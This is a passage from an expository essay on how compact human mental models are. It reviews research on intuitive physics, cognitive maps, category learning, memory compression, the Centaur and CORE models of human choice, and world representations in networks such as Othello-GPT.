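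The same program with the same noise settings could answer other questions. When ten people judged which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the program's for 89% of the towers. In the most complex experiment, people imagined somebody bumping a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the program's, but this dropped to 0.68 if the program ignored obstacles fixed to the table. Predicting the judgements from visible features such as a tower's height, without simulation, worked less well in every experiment. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's answers that each judgement drew on only three to seven simulations.

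This is good evidence that people can apply a few general principles to towers they have never seen, much as someone who can multiply doesn't need a times table. It is weaker evidence that the description of this ability is short, because although the researchers adjusted only a few numbers, the physics engine they used has many thousands of lines of code. The correlations are also with averages over ten or so people, so they don't show that any one person's judgements follow the program closely.

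### Errors that a full simulation should not produce

Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) argue in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* that simulation is at most a small part of how people reason about objects. Suppose an airline loses a locked suitcase, and it turns up three days later, battered but still locked. The owner knows that the shirt packed inside is still there. A simulation would require details of what happened to the suitcase on the way, but the owner can answer at once from the rule that things stay inside closed containers. People do seem to use such shortcuts. In an experiment by Kevin Smith and colleagues, people watched a bouncing ball and predicted which of two targets it would reach first. When the layout left only one possible answer, people gave it much earlier than a simulation model predicted.

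People's grasp of physics also varies with the task. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains*, by Smith, Battaglia and Edward Vul, concerns a pendulum whose string is cut in mid-swing. According to Davis and colleagues, people did very badly when they had to draw the path of the falling weight, and some got its shape entirely wrong. They were much more accurate when they had to place a bucket to catch the weight, though a single physics engine ought to serve for both tasks. People also make systematic mistakes about balance beams, even though these are a simple kind of block tower. Davis and Marcus found that rough perception of the blocks' positions could not explain these mistakes.

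Other errors violate the rules of probability. If a cannonball hits a ball and the ball then lands on grass in 40 of 100 simulations, the ball must land on grass in at least 40 of them. Anyone who answers by counting simulations should never rate "hit, then grass" as more likely than "grass". In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) tested this with 60 people, who watched clips lasting about 0.7 seconds. In each clip, a ball dropped towards a hole in a lawn while a cannonball approached from the side. Participants saw eight of the clips twice, rating the chance of "grass" one time and "hit, then grass" the other. On average, they gave "grass" a 37.4% chance and "hit, then grass" a 44.7% chance, and 72% of participants made the error on average across the clips.

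Ludwin-Peery and colleagues repeated the experiment with other wordings and scenes, in samples of 180 and 100 people, and found the same error. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that the error occurs in some physical tasks but not others. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports that people routinely lose track of which object is which, and often reverse the order of events when they predict what will happen.

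### Simulating only part of the scene

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, replied that people do simulate but sometimes leave things out. The question about grass doesn't mention the cannonball, so a person might answer it without imagining the cannonball.

Suppose the cannonball has a 60% chance of hitting the ball. The ball lands on the grass 90% of the time if it is hit and 5% of the time if it is not. The chance of "hit, then grass" is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. The chance of "grass" is 56%, because the ball might also land there after a miss. But someone who leaves out the cannonball will say 5%. If this happens 13% of the time, the average answer for "grass" falls to 0.87 × 56% + 0.13 × 5%, or about 49%. People then appear to think "hit, then grass" is more likely than "grass", even though nobody has miscounted a simulation.

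Bass and colleagues tested this on 60 new participants and 15 scenes, including many in which leaving out the cannonball should not produce the error. They took the separate chances from people's own ratings and adjusted one number, the probability that people include the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it, which fit best at 87%. The model then predicted the difference between the two answers in each scene with a correlation of 0.91. Over all 15 scenes, people rated "hit, then grass" about 6 points less likely than "grass", as they should. In the four scenes most like the original ones, they rated it 9 points more likely. People also made the error in some scenes where the model predicted little or none.

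A person who simulates part of a scene has to decide which part. Comparing every possible selection with a simulation of the whole scene would take more effort than simulating only a part would save. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) suggest that people add objects to the simulation as it runs. Their program starts with only a ball and the floor. It moves the imagined ball a little, checks the picture near the ball's new position, and adds any obstacle it finds there. It gradually drops obstacles it no longer needs.

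Chen and colleagues asked 220 people to predict where a ball would land after falling through a set of obstacles, then tested their memory of one obstacle's position. The just-in-time program's predictions of which obstacles people would remember correlated with the results at 0.87. A rival model, which picks the set of objects that best balances accuracy against size, did almost as well, at 0.82. A further experiment included obstacles that the ball would touch without changing which of five bins it landed in. The rival model leaves these out because they don't affect the answer, but people remembered them well. In this experiment, the correlation was 0.84 for the just-in-time program and −0.65 for the rival.

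These results answer the objection that simulating a cluttered scene would take too much memory, and they are the best evidence here that the model a person uses at one moment can be very small. It can be small partly because the picture stays on the screen, where people can look things up, as with O'Regan's "outside memory". Someone planning a route through their home town from an armchair has to recall the landmarks. Chen and colleagues also note that their scenes were still except for one moving object and contained only a few obstacles that mattered.

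The fact that a small model fits one laboratory task doesn't show that one small model could cover everything a person reasons about. In these experiments, the experimenters choose the objects, tell people what to predict, and decide what the simulation can ignore. Davis and colleagues point out that an ordinary household has perhaps a dozen kinds of cutting tool, and that engineers would struggle to simulate most of them. People know what happens to an egg in a hot pan because they have seen it; hardly anyone could work it out from physical chemistry. If knives, string and eggs each need separate assumptions, a person has to store all of them and know when to use each, and experiments with block towers can't show how many there are.

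### Maps, graphs and programs

In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats and people find their way with a "cognitive map". In the strict sense, such a map gives every place a position in one coordinate system, so its owner can work out the distance and direction between any two places. This is a compact way to store the layout of a town. The positions of 100 places take only 200 numbers, and the distances between all 4,950 pairs follow from them.

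Tolman's evidence included an experiment in which rats learned a roundabout route to food. When Tolman and his colleagues blocked that route and opened a fan of new paths, the path that the most rats chose pointed close to the food. However, a lamp stood near the food, so the rats might have headed for the light.

William Warren and colleagues tested the idea on people in *Wormholes in Virtual Space* (2017), using a maze that no consistent map could represent. Participants wore headsets and walked through a virtual hedge maze. Two "wormholes" moved them to another part of the maze and rotated them without any visible break. After learning where eight objects were, participants tried to walk straight to them. On average, their shortcuts pointed about 40 degrees away from the objects' true positions, close to the 45 degrees expected if they relied on the routes through the wormholes. The shortcuts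 implied a space with rips and folds, but the participants did not notice anything wrong.

Warren and colleagues concluded that people store a labelled graph, a network of places and paths with a rough length for each path and rough angles where paths meet. The lengths and angles need not fit together into one map. People may have used a graph only because the maze ruled out a proper map, and they may form one in real towns. But anyone who regularly checked new paths against a single set of coordinates should have noticed the contradiction.

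A labelled graph has only a somewhat longer description than a map. Suppose 150 paths connect the 100 places. The graph needs 150 lengths and about 200 angles, while the map needs 200 coordinates, and both need a list of which places the paths connect. The graph needs more numbers because it doesn't use the geometry that ties the lengths and angles together, but it is still far shorter than a list of all the distances and directions between places. The wormhole experiments are evidence against a consistent map, but people could still be using a compact model such as a labelled graph.

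Many real places also contain repeated parts, such as the floors of an office block or the streets of a housing estate. *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (Kryven, Wyeth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people represent such places as short programs that describe a part once and then say where to copy it. Listing every square of a 20-by-20 maze, where each square is either wall or floor, takes 400 bits. If the maze consists of four copies of one 10-by-10 unit, the unit takes 100 bits and each copy takes about 12 more, to specify its position, its rotation and whether it is mirrored. The total is less than 150 bits.

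A program like this can also reduce the planning needed. Someone who has worked out how to search one unit can search the other copies in the same way. This route may be longer than the best possible one, since the best route sometimes leaves a unit half-searched and comes back later. Kryven and colleagues used this difference to test whether people plan by reusing searches. They had 30 people search for exits hidden in mazes built from repeated units, and analysed the results for 20 mazes. To model the searches, they had the language model GPT-4 write programs that rebuilt each maze, and favoured programs that were accurate and short. A planning algorithm then worked out one search for each repeated unit.

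People mostly searched one unit completely before moving to the nearest unsearched one. Where the theories predicted different moves, the program-based model matched people's choices better than either a planner that minimised the expected length of the search or one with limited foresight. This is evidence against the idea that people plan over the whole maze at once.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people represent the maze as a program. Someone who finished searching one room before entering the next would take much the same route, even without noticing that the rooms were alike. Mazes made of rooms with different layouts would help separate these explanations. The maze also stayed on the screen, so the experiment shows how people plan while they can see a layout, but not how they store one. Finally, Kryven and colleagues offered no reward for short searches, so people had little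 reason to look for better routes.

### Summaries and stored cases

Experiments on categories can test more directly whether people store a summary or particular cases. Prototype theories hold that a person who learns what a dog is stores an average or typical dog and compares new animals with it. Exemplar theories hold that the person stores individual dogs and judges a new animal by its total similarity to all of them. Only the collection of exemplars grows as the person meets more dogs.

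In an experiment that Michael Posner and Steven Keele published in 1968, people learned to sort dot patterns, each of which was a distorted version of one of a few originals. They never saw the originals during training, but afterwards they classified the originals better than other new patterns. This seemed to favour prototype theories, but exemplar theories predict it too, because each original lies in the middle of its distorted versions and so resembles all of them. To tell the theories apart, experimenters need an item that is typical of its category but looks like particular members of another.

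Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer built such a case in 1978. Their items had four features, such as size and colour, each with two possible values, written here as 1 and 0.

| Category A | Category B |
|---|---|
| 1110 | 1100 |
| 1010 | 0110 |
| 1011 | 0001 |
| 1101 | 0000 |
| 0111 | |

Each feature is usually 1 in category A, so its prototype is 1111. The item 1110 matches the prototype on three features and 1010 on only two, so a prototype theory predicts that 1110 is easier to learn. But 1110 differs by a single feature from two members of category B, whereas 1010 is that close to two other members of A and to no member of B.

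Exemplar models turn these differences into predictions. Roger Shepard found that the chance of treating two things as equivalent falls exponentially with the distance between them, as Conklin explains in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*. In an exemplar model, the probability of answering "A" is an item's total similarity to the A items divided by its total similarity to all nine. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by one fifth, the model puts 1110 in the right category 76% of the time and 1010 92% of the time. Medin and Schaffer found that people learned 1010 more easily than 1110.

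Many later experiments used the same nine items, and exemplar models usually fitted the results better than prototype models did. One reason is that stored cases preserve information that an average discards, such as how much the members of a category vary, which features occur together and which members are exceptions. Another reason is that exemplar models are flexible. They behave much like prototype models if similarity falls slowly with distance, because every stored case then affects every decision, and like a list of memorised answers if it falls quickly. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that people store every case.

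Around 2000, the psychologists David Smith and John Paul Minda argued that this set of items gives exemplar models an unfair advantage. People see the same nine items over and over, and the two categories have little internal structure. Listing all nine items with their categories takes only 45 bits, so there is hardly any reason to summarise them. In experiments with larger, more orderly categories, Smith and Minda found that prototype models fitted better, especially early in learning. They suggested that people begin with a summary and memorise individual items later.

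In 1994 Robert Nosofsky, who developed the best-known exemplar model, and two colleagues described a compromise in which the learner looks for a simple rule and stores only the exceptions to it. English past tenses have the same structure, with a regular rule and irregular verbs as exceptions. This model also accounted for results on Medin and Schaffer's items.

In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire reported that people with amnesia could learn to classify dot patterns about as well as other people, though they were much worse at recognising which patterns they had seen. This suggests that the brain stores category knowledge separately from memories of particular cases. But Nosofsky and Safa Zaki showed in 1998 that an exemplar model could reproduce the result with a single store of blurred memories, since blurring harms recognition much more than it harms classification.

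Exemplar theories make the thinking part of the mind look very simple. One similarity formula with a few adjustable numbers can handle dogs, chairs and dot patterns. But the formula is useless without the stored cases, which make up most of the description. The experiments cannot show how large that store is outside the laboratory, because nobody knows how many dogs a person remembers, or in how much detail.

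### Remembering as lossy compression

Theories of memory have to explain why people forget most details but keep some. *Interplay of episodic and semantic memory arises from adaptive compression* (Nagy, Orbán and Wu, 2025) starts from the idea that remembering resembles lossy compression. Lossy methods such as JPEG save space by permanently discarding some of the information in a picture, then fill the gaps when they rebuild it. Rate-distortion theory describes this trade-off mathematically, relating the number of bits kept (the rate) to how far the rebuilt version differs from the original (the distortion).

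In the brain, general knowledge of the world would fill the gaps. Psychologists call this knowledge semantic memory and distinguish it from episodic memory, which holds particular events. Suppose someone tries to remember a list of twelve words, including "bed", "rest" and "awake". Storing each word separately, from a vocabulary of 40,000, takes about 15 bits per word, or 183 for the list. If the person notices that the list is about sleep, and knows about 60 words on that subject, they can store the theme in 15 bits and each word in about 6, for a total of 86. With room for only 50 bits, they could keep the theme and five of the words, then guess the rest from the theme.

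Such guesses should make memories more typical than the events were. In a 1995 experiment by Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, 36 students heard lists of words that were each related to a word missing from the list. On average, the students falsely recalled the missing word 40% of the time. Nagy and colleagues give the example of the man on the Monopoly box, who has no monocle. When shown the real picture beside one with a monocle added, most people choose the altered one, presumably because they expect an old-fashioned rich man to wear a monocle. Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026), in *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, report a related bias towards physical stability in short-term memory for towers, which suggests that knowledge of physics also affects what people remember.

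People tend to remember surprising events in particular detail. Compression by a fixed model predicts the opposite, because such a model treats anything surprising as noise, so surprising details should be lost first. People can also tell apart thousands of similar pictures, which would be impossible if they remembered only the theme of each.

Nagy and colleagues trace the mistake to the assumption that the model is already correct. People use general knowledge to compress their experiences, but they also have to learn that knowledge from the same experiences. Someone learning to make coffee in a stovetop pot might decide that the beans and the grind matter and forget everything else about each attempt. One day the coffee tastes terrible because they filled the pot with cold water. Comparing this attempt with earlier ones would reveal the cause, but they have no record of the water's temperature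 because it was irrelevant under their model.

They could avoid this by keeping track of every theory about which things affect which, but the number of theories grows too fast. Four variables allow 543 possible patterns of cause and effect, and five allow more than 29,000. Nagy and colleagues propose that people instead work with one theory, or very few, and store an event in more detail the more it surprises them. People would then store little about an ordinary cup of coffee, because general knowledge can fill in the rest, but they would remember a terrible one in detail, including the cold tap, and those details might later help them correct the theory.

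If people keep only one theory at a time, the order in which they learn things should matter. In a study by Bonan Zhao and colleagues, people worked out how the stripes and spots on a "magic egg" changed the length of another object. More people found the full rule when they saw eggs with only one of these features first and eggs with both later. People who saw the eggs with both features first often understood the simpler eggs when they reached them, but could not apply what they had learned to the earlier ones. We would expect this if they had not known which details of the earlier eggs to remember.

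People also often learn two tasks better one after the other than mixed together, whereas ordinary neural networks tend to forget the earlier task unless training mixes them. But mixing helps people in some experiments, especially when they have to notice fine differences between categories. In computer simulations by Nagy and Orbán, a learner with only general knowledge often settled on too few categories. Storing even a few past events helped it find the right number, and storing the most surprising ones helped more. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether storing events at different levels of detail protects human learners from this kind of error.

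Their theory combines a compact model with a store of particular events, but separates them less cleanly than Simon did when he treated memory as part of the environment. The model determines which details go into the store, and a person needs it to rebuild an event from the details that remain. A faint memory of an ordinary breakfast may take only a few bits to describe, provided the reader already has a description of that person's usual breakfasts.

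## Models fitted to human behaviour

An exemplar formula can sort dot patterns and a physics engine can predict falling blocks, but neither can do both. Each can be small partly because it ignores everything else that people do. In 1990 the psychologist Allen Newell called for unified theories covering many kinds of task. Psychologists now have enough data to fit a single model to people's choices in more than a hundred experiments, and they have begun to find out how small such a model can be.

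### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained on text. They assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Binz and colleagues wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and chose, and what happened next. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and added about 100 million new ones, or 0.15% of the total. They trained only the new parameters, so that the resulting model, also called Centaur, gave higher probabilities to the choices people had made.

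Researchers score such models by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%. (Strictly, this is a geometric mean.) Converted in this way, the results were:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
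| A familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions from a law-school admission test | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur predicted the behaviour of new people better than the specialised models did in all but one experiment. The tests on new tasks varied in difficulty. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the game the same. Psych-101 had no games with exactly three slot machines, but it had some with more. The logic questions were a bigger departure because Binz and colleagues had kept all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data.

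### Prediction without human limits

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers tested Centaur on tasks where human performance has well-known limits. Bowers (2025) reported online that it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly, whereas people can usually manage about seven. It could also respond accurately in one millisecond when asked to. Bowers told *Science* that an analogue clock and a digital clock can show the same time although they work quite differently inside. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique by Bowers and colleagues, adds that even a model that passed such tests might not explain anything, because a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. The objection also affects what Centaur can show about how large a description of a human mind must be, since such a description would have to include the mind's limits.

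A rule can also predict a person's choices well without behaving like a person. Suppose two slot machines swap their chances of paying out after 50 of 100 turns, and a player notices and switches once. The rule "repeat the last choice" then predicts 98 of the player's last 99 choices, but when the rule plays by itself, it never switches. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play a similar game by itself, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine long after the swap. In another game, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same kind of game, so the two teams disagree about how well Centaur generates behaviour.

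Another worry is that Centaur ignores the task and continues patterns in the text. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions in four tasks to "Please choose option A", and Centaur kept giving the previously correct answers. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested similar models on 27 experiments. Removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage over guessing by only 16%. But when Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points", the predictions became worse than guessing. The models therefore depend heavily on the content of the experiment, though they can often do without the instructions.

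Binz has conceded much of the argument about explanation. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet provide a new theory of the mind but could serve as a benchmark for theories. In a later research proposal, he described Centaur as a black box, "not explanatory in itself". *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how psychologists can use the benchmark. They start with a model that people can understand and revise it until it predicts choices in a task nearly as well as Centaur. The gap in accuracy between the two models shows roughly how much predictable behaviour the simpler one still misses.

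### How many parameters are enough

Centaur has 70 billion parameters, far more than it needs for its results on familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. A model with 600 million could match Centaur at predicting new people's choices if training could adjust enough of the model. In their main comparison of eight models, the typical probability that a model assigned to people's actual choices ranged only from 58% to 60%. The models seemed close to a ceiling, perhaps because the rest of people's behaviour in these tasks is unpredictable.

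Size mattered much more on new experiments. The same eight models ranged from 36% to 45% on 18 experiments that none of them had trained on, and the largest model in each family did best. This may be because larger language models have stored more general knowledge, which helps when they haven't trained on similar experiments. Oh and Gobet didn't test this explanation.

The new experiments came from Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 that Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). It contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people across hundreds of experiments. Centaur predicted responses in Psych-201's unfamiliar tasks better than Llama did, which is evidence that Centaur had learned more than the details of its training experiments.

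### How CORE works

Centaur and the smaller models all began as language models, trained on a great deal of text before they were fitted to any experiments. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) built a model without starting from a language model. They combined several long-established ideas about memory and learning in CORE ("contextual retrieval and encoding"), which has 452,608 parameters, about 150,000 times fewer than Centaur.

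CORE takes in the transcript of a session as phonemes, the units of sound in spoken words. It represents each phoneme as a list of 128 numbers learned during training. These numbers pass through six layers of memory. Each layer adds what it retrieves to its input and sends the result to the next layer, so later layers can respond to longer and more abstract patterns. CORE converts the last layer's output into a probability for each button the participant could press.

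Each layer contains four memories, which are empty at the start of every session. At each phoneme, a memory does the following:

1. It calculates a key, which serves as a label for the current input. It also calculates a forgetting factor and a learning rate, so how much it forgets and learns depends on the context.
2. It fades what it has already stored, according to the forgetting factor.
3. It uses the key to retrieve a prediction of the input, then subtracts the prediction from the actual input. The difference is the prediction error.
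4. It stores the error under the key, multiplied by the learning rate.
5. It calculates a query and retrieves whatever it has stored under similar keys.

The retrieval step follows the formula

yₜ = Σᵢ βᵢ vᵢ (k̄ᵢ · qₜ).

Here yₜ is what the memory retrieves at step *t*, and the sum covers every step *i* so far. vᵢ is the error stored at step *i*, and βᵢ is the learning rate at that step. k̄ᵢ is the key stored at step *i*, which has faded since then, and k̄ᵢ · qₜ measures how closely it matches the current query, qₜ. Like exemplar theories, the formula weights past experiences by their similarity to the present.

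Suppose a slot machine pays 10 points twice, the learning rate is one half, and stored values don't fade. The memory first predicts 0, so the error is 10 and it stores 5. The second time it predicts 5, so the error is 5 and it adds 2.5. A query that matches the machine's key exactly now retrieves 7.5, and one with a similarity of 0.8 retrieves 6. CORE's memories store lists of 32 numbers instead of single payouts, but the arithmetic is the same.

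### What CORE predicts

Binz and Schulz used the part of Psych-201 in which people answer by pressing buttons. They fitted CORE to 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments and tested it on 597,873 choices from other sessions of the same studies. For comparison, they trained a Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with the same number of layers and the same width as CORE. They also removed CORE's components one at a time. The second column below gives each model's score as a typical probability, and the third gives how many of 67 published findings the model reproduced when it made all the choices itself.

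| Model | Probability given to people's choices | Findings reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 64.5% | 50 |
| CORE storing inputs instead of errors | 64.0% | – |
| CORE with fragments of written words instead of phonemes | 63.7% | – |
| CORE without forgetting | 63.0% | 42 |
| CORE with one layer instead of six | 54.6% | 22 |
| Transformer | 57.7% | – |
| Centaur | 52.2% | – |

CORE beat the Transformer in all 62 studies and Centaur in 47. The comparison with the Transformer is fairer, since both models were trained on the same choices. Centaur was trained on the smaller Psych-101, which lacked some of the test experiments, while CORE's training data included other people's choices in every one. Binz and Schulz did not test CORE on experiments left out of its training. Oh and Gobet found that small models fell behind on new experiments, so CORE might too.

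Removing components shows that the stack of layers accounts for most of the model's performance. Storing prediction errors, the idea with the strongest roots in theories of learning, adds only half a percentage point. Using phonemes instead of word fragments adds slightly more, but not necessarily because people think in sounds. The word-fragment version needed over 1.7 million parameters just to represent its input, compared with about 11,000 for phonemes. It fitted the training data better but new sessions worse, so it may have had too many parameters for the amount of data.

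The 67 findings are a better test than prediction alone, because a rule such as "repeat the last choice" would fail most of them. CORE reproduced all 11 findings about exploration and 10 of 11 about learning from rewards, but only 7 of 12 about language and social judgement. It detected ungrammatical sentences no better than chance, for example. Binz and Schulz suggest that many of these tasks depend on knowledge that people acquire outside the laboratory. People in another study learned categories better when they practised one rule at a time instead of mixing them, but CORE did not.

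CORE's internal quantities also behave somewhat as psychological theories predict. In 17 experiments made up of separate games, learning rates tended to fall as a game went on, as they should when evidence accumulates, and stored information faded faster when a new game began. Still, Binz and Schulz concede that "CORE's principles are interpretable, but its computations are not". The five steps above do not explain why training gave the 452,608 parameters their values.

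CORE appeared in October 2026, and other researchers do not seem to have published responses to it. Some of the objections to Centaur apply less to CORE, since its memory fades and has a fixed size. But none of the 67 findings is about how many digits people can remember, so nobody has shown that CORE's limits resemble human ones.

### How much CORE's description covers

CORE's parameters take up about 14.5 million bits, or 1.8 megabytes, when stored at 32 bits each. This is close to Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of how much information an English speaker learns about the language. The 1.8-megabyte figure excludes the separate software that converts spelling into phonemes, which needs its own pronunciation rules.

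The parameters probably contain much less information than that. Binz and Schulz calculated a score that penalises a model for parameters that have to be set precisely. In bits, it is roughly the length of a description of all 7 million training choices, for a reader who already has CORE's design and the rest of each transcript. CORE's total is about 5 million bits, compared with 6.6 million for the Transformer. About 4.4 million of CORE's bits specify the choices themselves, because the model can't predict them exactly, which leaves roughly 600,000 for the parameters. The calculation relies on a crude approximation, but it suggests that a very compact model can capture most of the regularities found so far in these choices.

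The model describes behaviour given a transcript that explains the rules, lists the options and reports every payout. Experimenters also tend to invent slot machines and alien planets so that differences in what people already know won't affect the results. Binz and Schulz narrowed the tasks further by leaving out answers given as numbers, words or free text, which are the most likely to reveal what someone knows. Sessions usually last less than an hour, and CORE has no long-term memory. Its small size is therefore good evidence for a simple account of how people learn and choose in such tasks, much as Simon expected, but almost no evidence about the size of the knowledge that he assigned to the environment.

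### Two gambles and a nurse

Suppose someone can take £4 for certain or a 50% chance of £10, and the screen shows them everything relevant to the choice. If two-thirds of people take the £4, a model that always gives this option a probability of 67% predicts strangers' choices about as well as it can. After watching one person make twenty such choices, it could predict that person's choices better by adjusting a single number for how much they dislike risk.

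Even in laboratory tasks, predicting a particular person is harder than predicting people in general. Binz and colleagues gave language models facts about each participant in Psych-201, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, but the models' predictions of that person's responses hardly changed. A person's behaviour in another task might be more informative, but neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 links a person's sessions across experiments.

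Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected linked data from 601 people, each assigned six of twelve tasks. They trained a model to predict a person's responses in one task from a record of their behaviour in the same task or another one. When they replaced that record with somebody else's, the typical probability the model gave to people's responses fell from 45.4% to 42.4% in tasks about risk and delay, but only from 45.8% to 45.6% in tasks about categories and estimation. A person's record contains useful information about them, but so far it has improved predictions only slightly.

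Suppose a nurse finds a patient slightly confused two days after a hip operation, with lower blood pressure than in the morning. The nurse could call a doctor, take the blood pressure again or wait an hour. A model of the average nurse might often predict the right action from the ward's rules and general medical knowledge. But this nurse also knows that the patient gets muddled every evening, that the monitor by the bed tends to read low, and that an earlier patient with the same signs had a serious infection. These facts don't follow from one another or from any general account of how people learn and choose. Without any one of them, the nurse might have decided differently.

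A correct prediction of the nurse's choice would reveal very little of what the nurse knows. A choice among three actions conveys at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, however much the nurse knows. Testing whether a model had reproduced the nurse's knowledge would require many patients and many unrelated questions.

A model like CORE might use the missing facts well if someone added them to the transcript, but the facts would then be in the input, not the model. Even then, CORE could not hold a career's worth of them, because its memories contain only 24,576 numbers. At 32 bits each, that is less than 800,000 bits, under a thousandth of Landauer's estimate for what a person remembers.

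## What is found inside trained networks

Centaur can predict people's choices well without anyone knowing how. But researchers can examine a trained network far more fully than a brain. They can record the activity of every unit, change it, and run the same input again. This makes networks useful for studying whether a learner that only has to predict what comes next acquires one coherent model of whatever produces its data or a large collection of heuristics, which is hard to settle in people.

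### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. It started with no information about the rules or about which squares were next to each other. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The error rate was only 0.02% for a version whose training games left out one of the four possible opening moves, so the model had not simply memorised games.

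Li and colleagues looked for the board inside Othello-GPT by training a probe, a separate small network that takes Othello-GPT's internal activity and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about roughly 26% when applied to a copy of Othello-GPT with random parameters, so the probe was not working out the board by itself. They also changed Othello-GPT's activity partway through its calculation until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black on E6. Othello-GPT's predictions then shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so the network was using this information to choose moves.

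Simpler probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Since the players alternate, the same activity means "black" on one move and "white" on the next, and a weighted sum cannot account for this. Once the researchers used the labels "mine" and "yours", simple probes worked, and they could change the predicted moves by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity.

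In 2024, other researchers studied how the network works out the state of the board and found evidence that it uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule might be that if black has just played D3, with a white disc on D4 and a black one on D5, then D4 turns black. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single concise procedure, but their best guess was that it does not. So Othello-GPT has an implicit model of the board, even if it updates that model only with heuristics.

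A programmer would state the trapping rule once and apply it to every square and direction. Writing it out separately for each starting square, direction and number of trapped discs gives 960 rules. The network may have needed separate rules because information passes through only eight layers before each prediction, too few to replay a long game move by move. The 960 rules can still have a short description if they are exact copies of one pattern, because a few lines of code can then generate them all. Any exceptions and errors specific to individual rules would have to be listed as well. The 2024 work does not establish how close the rules are to exact copies.

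### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

Predicting legal moves can be a very weak test of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the game. Vafa and colleagues therefore look at longer sequences. A model should treat exactly the same continuations as possible after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and if the positions differ, it should treat some continuation as possible after one sequence but not the other.

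They applied these tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections, and the start and end points came from a record of taxi rides. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions, such as "east" or "north". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if traffic changed the effective lengths of the streets, and a third from random wandering. The researchers also tested the networks with forced detours, sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

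| Training routes | Routes to the same place treated alike | Valid routes without detours | Valid with detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes did well on ordinary journeys. Nearly all its turns were legal, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of start and destination were the shortest possible. A probe could identify the current intersection from the network's activity 91% of the time. But the network usually treated two ways of reaching the same intersection as if they led to different places, and a few unexpected turns were enough to make it fail.

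Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that each network's directions implied. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting maps had streets that ran in a different direction from their label and streets that would have to pass above others. Occasional errors do not explain these maps, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

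However, the map in this comparison came from the network trained on random routes, which handled detours well. A network can therefore imply an impossible map and still be useful for navigation, so a strange reconstruction is weaker evidence of practical failure than poor performance on detours.

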